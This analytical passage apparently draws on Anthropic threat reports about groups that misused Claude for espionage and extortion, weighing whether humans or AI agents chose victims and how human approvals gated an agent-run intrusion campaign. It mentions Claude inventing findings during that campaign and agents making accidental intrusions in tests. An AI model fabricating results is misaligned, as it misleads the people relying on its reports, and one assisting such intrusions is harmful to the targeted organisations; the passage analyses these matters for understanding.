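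Humans may choose the victims because AI does it badly, or because they already know whom they want to attack. A spy agency chooses targets based on what its government wants to learn. It would probably still make that choice itself even if Claude were excellent at proposing victims, much as it would when working with a skilled human hacker.

GTG-20006 and GTG-50014 both used Claude models during the same eight or nine months, so they had access to similar models. Their aims probably explain much of the difference in how they chose victims. The Russian spies wanted information about Ukraine and its drones, and a human made each targeting decision. The criminals wanted any data they could sell or use for extortion, and relied heavily on automated searches.

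That doesn't show that the models would have chosen well. Searching apps for leaked keys needs no judgement about which company is worth attacking, so the criminals didn't have to trust an agent with that choice. None of these reports describes operators who gave an agent a broad aim, let it propose organisations to attack, and then followed or rejected its advice.

The approvals in the GTG-1002 campaign are ambiguous for the same reason. Graham described them to Congress as a limitation, because the attack couldn't progress without a human. But the operators had built the harness and may have wanted to approve each break-in, since a careless one could expose the whole campaign. Claude's invented findings gave the operators another reason to check, and both reasons could have applied at once.

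Logs could help distinguish between the two explanations. If a criminal group with no fixed victims asked an agent for shortlists, repeatedly discarding them would suggest that the agent chose badly, while attacking whatever it recommended and earning more than from victims chosen by hand would suggest that it chose well. The accidental intrusions during tests can't settle the question, because those agents were working on assigned tasks.

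GTG-20006 partly matched such an arrangement. It used AI to gather public information and build target lists for phishing, while a human still made the individual targeting decisions. Anthropic doesn't report how often that human rejected a name on the lists.
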